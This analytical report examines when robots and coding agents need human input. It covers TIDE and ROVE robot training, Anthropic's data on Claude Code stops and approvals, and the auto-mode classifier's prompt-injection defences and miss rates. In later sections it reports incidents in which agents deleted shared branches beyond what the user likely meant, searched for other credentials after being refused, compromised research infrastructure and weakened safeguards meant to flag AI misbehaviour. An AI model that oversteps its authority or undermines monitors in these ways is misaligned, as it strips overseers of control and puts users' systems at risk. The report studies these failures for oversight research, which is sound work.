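Retraining in RECAP took an average of about 200 hours on a high-end chip, so a correction could not help the robot the same morning unless many chips shared the work. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) shorten this wait in *Training in Deployment* with a system called TIDE. While a two-armed robot works, with an operator ready to take over, its policy trains on eight such chips. After every five successful episodes, the system produces a new version of the policy. The robot switches versions only between episodes, so the policy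 stays fixed within each one.

TIDE labels each stretch of 50 actions by whether the person or the robot produced it, and discards stretches that mix the two. The policy receives this label as an input during training. At test time, the label is always "human", even though no person is controlling the robot, so the robot in effect imitates its operator.

The researchers compared TIDE with three other policies:

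- the starting policy, which had learned only from demonstrations
- the starting policy after training on additional demonstrations, matched to the amount of data that TIDE collected
- a "fixed policy" version, in which the operator corrected the starting policy for as long as in TIDE, but all the training came afterwards

They tested each policy 20 times on each task with no takeovers allowed. They measured progress as the share of milestones reached and also counted complete successes. TIDE and the fixed-policy version made more progress than the other two on every task. The table compares TIDE with the fixed-policy version.

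| Task | Milestones | TIDE's progress | TIDE's complete successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a screwdriver bit | Pick up, insert | Same | Same |
| Folding a towel | Flatten, first fold, second fold | Higher | 1 more |
| Hanging a towel | Pick up hanger, place towel, hang hanger | Same | 1 more |
| Packing a chain | Place chain, close lid, tuck flaps | Higher | 2 more |

Four extra successes in 80 attempts could easily be luck, and Gu and colleagues call the two methods comparable. Updating the policy during the session had no clear effect on how well the robot performed at the end, but it let the robot improve while it was still working. Each session took less than an hour from the first attempt to the final policy, not counting setup and the final tests.

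The labels may have helped more. On the screwdriver task, TIDE reached 80% of the milestones, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% when it learned only from the human stretches of the session. Each test had 40 milestones, so these gaps are six and five milestones, on one task.

### Why the falling intervention ratio doesn't show independence

The operator's share of control fell during the screwdriver session and averaged 3.69% of the steps over the whole session. The robot worked for 21.6 minutes in the episodes that TIDE kept, and the operator controlled it for about 48 seconds of that.

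Gu and colleagues state that this ratio does not measure how well the robot performs alone. As with HIL-SERL, a brief takeover can save a whole attempt, and the operator's habits can change. TIDE also kept only successful episodes, so the 3.69% excludes episodes in which the operator tried to help and failed.

The final test shows that a robot can have a low ratio and still fail often without its operator. The robot reached 80% of the milestones, or 32 out of 40. It can't insert a bit that it hasn't picked up, so it must have completed between 12 and 16 of the 20 attempts. Even after training, it failed at least one in five attempts on its own, whereas every episode that counted toward the 3.69% ended in success.

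The ratio is more useful as a measure of the operator's workload. In *Genie Centurion* (2025), a similar system for training robots, one operator can supervise more robots as the intervention rate falls. At 3.69%, one person could in theory handle 27 robots, if no two needed help at once and the operator always knew which one to help. The TIDE and Sirius operators couldn't work this way because they had to watch a robot to know when to step in.

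Companies don't always distinguish between reducing human workload and making a robot more independent. Physical Intelligence reports that a newer model "significantly increases autonomy" in the laundry-folding robots of its partner Weave, and that adding Weave's own data to the model's training halves the number of interventions per load. That means less work for the people who intervene, but it doesn't show how many loads the robots would finish without help.

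### One correction can do two jobs

Sirius, RECAP and TIDE all use a correction twice, once to rescue the current attempt and once to train the policy. A correction can also be evidence about what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that when a person pushes a robot away or switches it off, the robot should learn about the reward from that action as well as change its current movement.

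They treat each human action as a choice from a set of options $C$. If $\psi(c)$ is the robot trajectory that option $c$ leads to, a person with reward function $r$ chooses $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that the person chooses better options more reliably. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, which gives the maximum-entropy model of IRL. For a comparison, there are two options, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. For the off switch, the options are to stop the robot where it is or to let it carry on.

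A physical push is slightly more complicated because it moves the robot at only one point. If $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned trajectory and $\Delta q$ is the push, Jeon and colleagues use

$$\psi(\Delta q) = \xi_R + A^{-1} \Delta q$$

where $A^{-1}$ spreads the change over the rest of the plan. The robot can then compare the resulting trajectory with those that other pushes would have produced.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and its user can either push it onto the bare floor or do nothing. The robot assigns a 50% probability to each of two cases. In the first, the user wants to protect the rug, and going around it is worth 2 more than going across. In the second, the user is in a hurry, and going across is worth 1 more. With $\beta = 1$, a user who wants to protect the rug would push with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or 88%, and a user in a hurry would push with probability $1/(1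 + e)$, or 27%. After a push, the probability that the user wants to protect the rug rises from 50% to $0.88/(0.88 + 0.27)$, or about 77%. The push sends the robot around the rug now and also makes it more likely to go around tomorrow.

The formula is the same whether the choice took place in training or in use. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a demonstration during training, followed by a correction and then a press of the off switch during deployment. If the choices are independent given the reward, the robot can simply multiply their probabilities. (They also point out that the choice between kinds of feedback is informative. In one of their simulations, a person switches the robot off because every available correction would send it through lava.)

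The method depends on knowing what the person could have done, which Jeon and colleagues see as a major concern for reward learning. In the rug example, if the user watches and doesn't push, the probability that the user wants to protect the rug falls to 14%. That is reasonable if the user is in the room and could have pushed. If the user has left and the robot still counts the lack of a push as a choice, it will become confident that the rug doesn't matter, even though the user had no chance to object.

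A correction can also help the robot at test time but make poor training data. In *ROVE*'s experiments with humanoid robots, operators first had to match their own pose to the robot's, and often hesitated or pulled the hand back before making progress. Their takeovers could still complete the task, but a policy trained to copy them directly did worse than the policy the researchers had started with, and often hesitated. *ROVE* instead uses a value function to favour the useful parts of each takeover. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

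When robots share what they learn, an operator's input can help one robot at test time and also train others. In AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying*, robots across a fleet add their own attempts and their operators' interventions to one pool of data, which is used to train a policy for all of them. When an operator frees one robot's stuck gripper, for example, the intervention also becomes training data for the rest of the fleet.

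### The name of a method doesn't fix its timing

IRL generally needs a person only during training, but one version of Reddy and colleagues' copilot used IRL during flight to infer the pilot's goal.

Demonstrations can also move from training to use. Wang, Qian and Johns (2026) introduce Instant-Fold, a policy for folding soft objects that receives one human demonstration as part of its input. From this it works out where to fold and in what order, and then does the same. Behavioural cloning would use a demonstration $d$ to change the policy's parameters $\theta$. Instant-Fold leaves $\theta$ alone and chooses actions from

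$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, d)$$

The demonstration isn't training by the usual definition, because the policy doesn't change. But it may feel exactly like training to the person folding the cloth, because they show the robot what to do and the robot does it.

Whether the person has to demonstrate the task again depends on whether the robot can reuse the recording. If the household always wants its towels folded the same way, the robot can reuse yesterday's demonstration and needs no further input from the person, just as if the demonstration had changed $\theta$. If the person wants a different fold each day, they have to provide a new demonstration or at least choose among old ones. A developer who retrained the policy every night would face the same problem, because storing the preference in the parameters instead of the input doesn't make it last any longer.

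### Do people ever leave the loop?

A broader objection to the distinction is that people are involved throughout a system's life. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning is fundamentally a human-in-the-loop process and divide it into four phases. In *development*, people define the problem, the available actions and the reward function. In *learning*, they may give feedback, advice or demonstrations. In *evaluation*, they test the policy and decide whether it is ready. In *deployment*, they choose where and how to use the agent, interact with it, and decide whether it should keep learning. The phases can repeat, so developers may return to the reward function after a failed evaluation.

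Their running example is a robot that finds its way through a forest to do jobs such as identifying tree species. Even if the robot drives itself, someone has to choose the job, judge whether the robot is safe, and handle any encounter with a person on the path.

This is a useful correction to the textbook picture of an agent learning alone from its environment. Taylor (2023) made an earlier version of the argument in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, which mentions a simulated boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward instead of completing its task. The boat was doing well as measured by its reward, so somebody outside the process had to notice that the reward was a bad measure.

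But people can be involved in a system's life without being needed for each of its actions. People design, load and repair a dishwasher, but it washes without them. Retzlaff and colleagues allow for this, since they make their claim "even when an agent eventually performs its task autonomously". Taylor also distinguishes between the decisions people have to make before an agent can learn and the help that only speeds up its learning. Retzlaff and colleagues are arguing about the whole life of a system, while Reddy and colleagues were asking about the finished agent doing its task, so both can be right about the same robot.

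A claim that a robot works without people is incomplete, though, unless it includes a period of time. The forest robot might need nobody for an afternoon but still need someone within a year, after a storm has blocked its paths or the foresters want to know something different about the trees. Taylor lists such changes as reasons to retrain an agent or rewrite its reward function.

### What fails if the person is absent?

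A better way to draw the line is to take one run of a system and ask what would fail during that run if the person were absent, and, separately, what would fail later. This works even when training and use happen in the same hour, because we don't have to label the hour as one or the other.

| System | What fails in this run | What fails later |
|---|---|---|
| Racing drone of Bahnam and colleagues | Nothing, unless it crashes | Repairs and camera calibration |
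| RECAP robot folding T-shirts | Nothing that depends on a correction | Further learning, without outcome labels |
| TIDE robot during a session | Attempts that the operator would have rescued | Further learning, because the operator has to confirm each success |
| Instant-Fold with a new fold | The choice of fold | The same, unless the recording can be reused |
| Camera-pointing drone | The choice of target | The same on every flight |

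For the TIDE robot, the answer can change within an hour. If the operator leaves after the first few episodes, the robot's policy is still close to the one it started with. By the end of the screwdriver session, the robot can finish at least 12 attempts in 20, but if the operator leaves then, nobody will be there to fix its next failure. The camera-pointing drone could go through the same session, with its policy updated every few flights, and still be unable to determine where to point its camera on the next flight.

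## When do language-model agents need a person?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. People help train it in some of the same ways they helped train the robots in earlier sections. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text, train it to imitate example answers, and then train it further against a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. Much of its later practice doesn't need a person to judge each attempt, because a program can test whether the code works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving progress in coding and mathematics, where results can be checked automatically.

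By the time a programmer uses a language-model agent, the people who wrote examples and compared answers to train it have finished their work, and the model's parameters normally stay fixed. The agent may still need her help because it lacks information, competence or authority. Suppose she asks it to make a web shop's checkout page faster. It might need to know whether the page still has to work in old browsers, which only she can tell it. It might misread a failing test until she points out the mistake. And it might need her permission to release the new page to customers.

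### Why the work stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often each of these happens. It examines when Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, stopped and when users interrupted it. A *turn* starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic's model Claude read samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and grouped the reasons. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation, not Anthropic's.

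| Who stopped the work | Reason | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | Information |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | Information |
| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | Information |
| Agent | To request missing credentials or access (12%) | Authority |
| Agent | To get approval before acting (11%) | Authority |
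| User | To supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) | Information or competence |
| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) | Competence |
| User | The user had enough help to continue alone (7%) | None of these |
| User | The user wanted to do the next step personally (7%) | None of these |
| User | To change the requirements partway through (5%) | Information |

On this reading, about 69% of the agent's stops were for information and 23% for authority. None of its common reasons for stopping was plainly a lack of competence, though an agent that can't tell which approach is better may present the decision as the user's to make. Competence problems appear mostly among the interruptions, which makes sense because an agent that doesn't notice its mistake has no reason to stop.

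Of the cases here, the 5% of interruptions that changed the requirements are most like the case of the pilot who notices an injured animal. The agent could not have learned the new requirements by asking at the start, because the user hadn't decided on them yet.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so training has taught this agent to seek human input at test time. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

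These data can't show how much the questions helped, because no comparison group of agents had to guess. Ren and colleagues made that comparison with their KnowNo kitchen robot. It succeeded much more often when it could ask, but they had deliberately made its instructions ambiguous. Coding requests are probably less ambiguous on average, so the average benefit of asking may well be smaller.

### Who decides what

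A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

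A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around 10 actions. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it made most of the decisions about planning as well as execution. So although a coding agent accepts a written instruction at the start, people mostly give it occasional input as it works.

The quality of that input seems to matter. A prompt from a user rated as a novice at the task led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to 12. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediate users and above. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

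Expertise here meant knowing the task. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This fits the idea that the agent supplies much of the coding skill and the user specifies what is wanted.

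Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value and month, which rules out some other explanations. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user whose session is going well has fewer chances to look confused, so some of the gap could come from how the model rated expertise.

### How long agents work without input

In Anthropic's February study, the median turn length was about 45 seconds and had barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

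That rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February.

The length of an agent's turn is a poor measure of whether it can work unattended. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and a turn that ends with a question counts the same as an equally long one that ends with finished work. An agent that correctly fixes a bug in two minutes has shown more independence than one that works for 40 minutes and then needs a person's help.

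By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

In Baum and Laux's terms, a user who approves each action is a gate, since the agent can't act without her. After she turns on automatic approval, she is a switch, and interrupting becomes her main way to correct the agent. The rise in interruptions among experienced users could therefore come from this change in role, and doesn't mean that their agents were worse. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as another possible explanation.

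As with the robots, the intervention rate needs context. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures are better evidence of improvement than either alone, but they still reflect the joint performance of people and agents.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex goals (67% of actions) than for the simplest (87%). If complex goals are riskier, one would want the reverse, although approving every step is also least practical when there are many steps. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none,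 so the true percentages for human involvement are probably lower.

All these figures come from one company's customers, mostly doing software work, and from models that newer ones have since replaced. The June study has later data but doesn't update the figures for turn length, automatic approval or interruptions. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents are most likely to run unattended in those sessions, so they would be the most useful to study.

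### Approval fatigue

Asking permission for everything can be less safe than it sounds, because people who click "approve" too often get tired and stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue* and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue. If 93% of the proposed actions were harmless, a perfectly careful user would have the same approval rate. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how often people approve harmful actions, and whether that rate rises as they answer more prompts in a day.

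Approval fatigue would change the cost rule, which treats each question separately and assumes a fixed probability $q$ that the person answers wrongly. With fatigue, every extra question raises $q$ for the others. Suppose an agent asks about 100 actions, two of which are dangerous. If the user reads only one prompt in five carefully and approves the rest, she will catch an average of 0.4 dangerous actions. If the agent could narrow the list to ten actions that included both dangerous ones, and she read all ten prompts carefully, she could catch both while reading half as many prompts.

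Fatigue also makes past approvals a less reliable guide to when an agent can stop asking. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent can safely take them without asking. That is reasonable if people consider each request, but if they are tired and approve almost everything out of habit, their approvals are weak evidence that the actions are safe.

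### A program that replaces many approvals

Users who didn't want constant prompts had two main alternatives. They could confine the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, but this takes work to set up and breaks tasks that need outside access. Or they could turn off the permission checks. Anthropic built *auto mode* as a compromise in which a second model does much of the approving.

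It handles each proposed action as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance, except for very broad permissions.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. For everything else, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
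4. If the quick check blocks the action, the classifier looks again and reasons through the decision before giving a final answer.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and brings in the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. Removing the other material protects the classifier from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a file or web page. (A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it looks suspicious.)

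Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on artificial attempts to send out private data.

| Test | Type of error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
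| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check greatly reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. At an error rate of 0.4%, a session with 40 harmless actions would have about a one-in-seven chance of at least one needless block, compared with about 97% without the second check. The agent could usually recover from a needless block by trying something else.

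The 17% is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier would miss if the agent tried them, not the share of all actions that are dangerous. It is the most important figure and also one of the least certain. The classifier missed about nine of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%.

Whether auto mode makes a user safer depends on what she did before. It is a large improvement for someone who had turned off the checks completely, because it blocks roughly five dangerous actions in six. Anthropic says it could be less safe for someone who carefully reviews every action, and advises against using it to replace careful review of high-stakes systems. The most interesting comparison would be with a tired user who approves nearly everything, but Anthropic gives no error rate for people.

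In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The agent was able to do that, but it was unclear what the user had authorised.

### How much agents can do unaided

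Much longer tasks are now within agents' reach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*. It gives agents tasks of different lengths, where length means how long a human expert takes, and fits a curve to their success rates. A simple form of the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the agent succeeds half the time.

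*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

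This doesn't mean a person can leave such an agent alone for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually work several times faster than people. The required reliability matters even more. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a made-up $\beta$ of 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

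The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that factor applied to a 40-hour horizon, the true value could be between about 17 and 92 hours.

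Results from actual work are lower. OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents. The second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November. Its main figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time for the task | Finished without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
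|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but more than half of the tasks in both groups still failed or needed help. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The table understates the improvement if they assigned harder tasks as the agents got better, and overstates it if they learned which tasks suited the agents. The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), adds that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A success rate that included those tasks would have been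 little evidence of whether the researcher could leave the agents to work alone.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He extrapolated METR's scale to the best models as of September 1 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data.

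Some of this gap may reflect missing information more than a lack of skill. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that someone with no background knowledge can attempt them. They therefore depend little on private information and test mainly competence. A real request from an OpenAI researcher can depend on last week's meeting or on an unstated preference about how to run an experiment. An agent that fails because nobody told it these things counts as failing unaided, even if it had the necessary skill. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible.

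But missing information is unlikely to be the only reason agents need a person. The METR update also included work that calls for judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

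A programmer who wants a well-specified function with good tests can often let the agent work alone. If she wants the agent to choose the next research project, she can expect to be needed for longer, because no test can check the choice and she may not be able to describe a good one in advance.

### Why ability doesn't settle what an agent may do

Even an agent that never made a technical mistake could exceed its authority. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. The commands worked, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, an agent was refused access partway through a task and searched the computer's settings for other credentials instead of asking. A more skilled agent would have been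 better at finding such credentials, but they might have been meant for a different task.

Greater ability can therefore be a reason to give an agent less freedom. OpenAI tightened its controls in July 2026 after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In October, it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

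Users can grant an agent some authority before it starts work. Auto mode, for example, lets them list the servers and services that the agent may treat as trusted, so it doesn't have to ask about them each time.

But a user can't grant authority she doesn't have. The programmer with the web shop may be free to change the code but need a colleague's permission to alter the customer database. The *Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop* paper treats finding the right person as a separate design problem, since a payment may need a particular manager's approval and a compliance question may have to go to a designated officer. Anyone who knows the answer can respond to an information request.

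A law can also require a person regardless of what the agent's owner would prefer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and for judging creditworthiness. An ordinary coding agent wouldn't normally fall into it, but an agent that ranks job applicants could. Providers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, in proportion to its risks and autonomy. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

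- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

None of this generally requires a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people normally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, a person who monitors the work and can step in could be enough, which is why Baum and Laux read the article as requiring a switch.

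The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Anthropic similarly argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, but the argument deserves to be taken seriously because of approval fatigue. The alternative, a stop button, only helps if someone is paying attention when the agent goes wrong, and a user who has turned on automatic approval may be working in another window or asleep.
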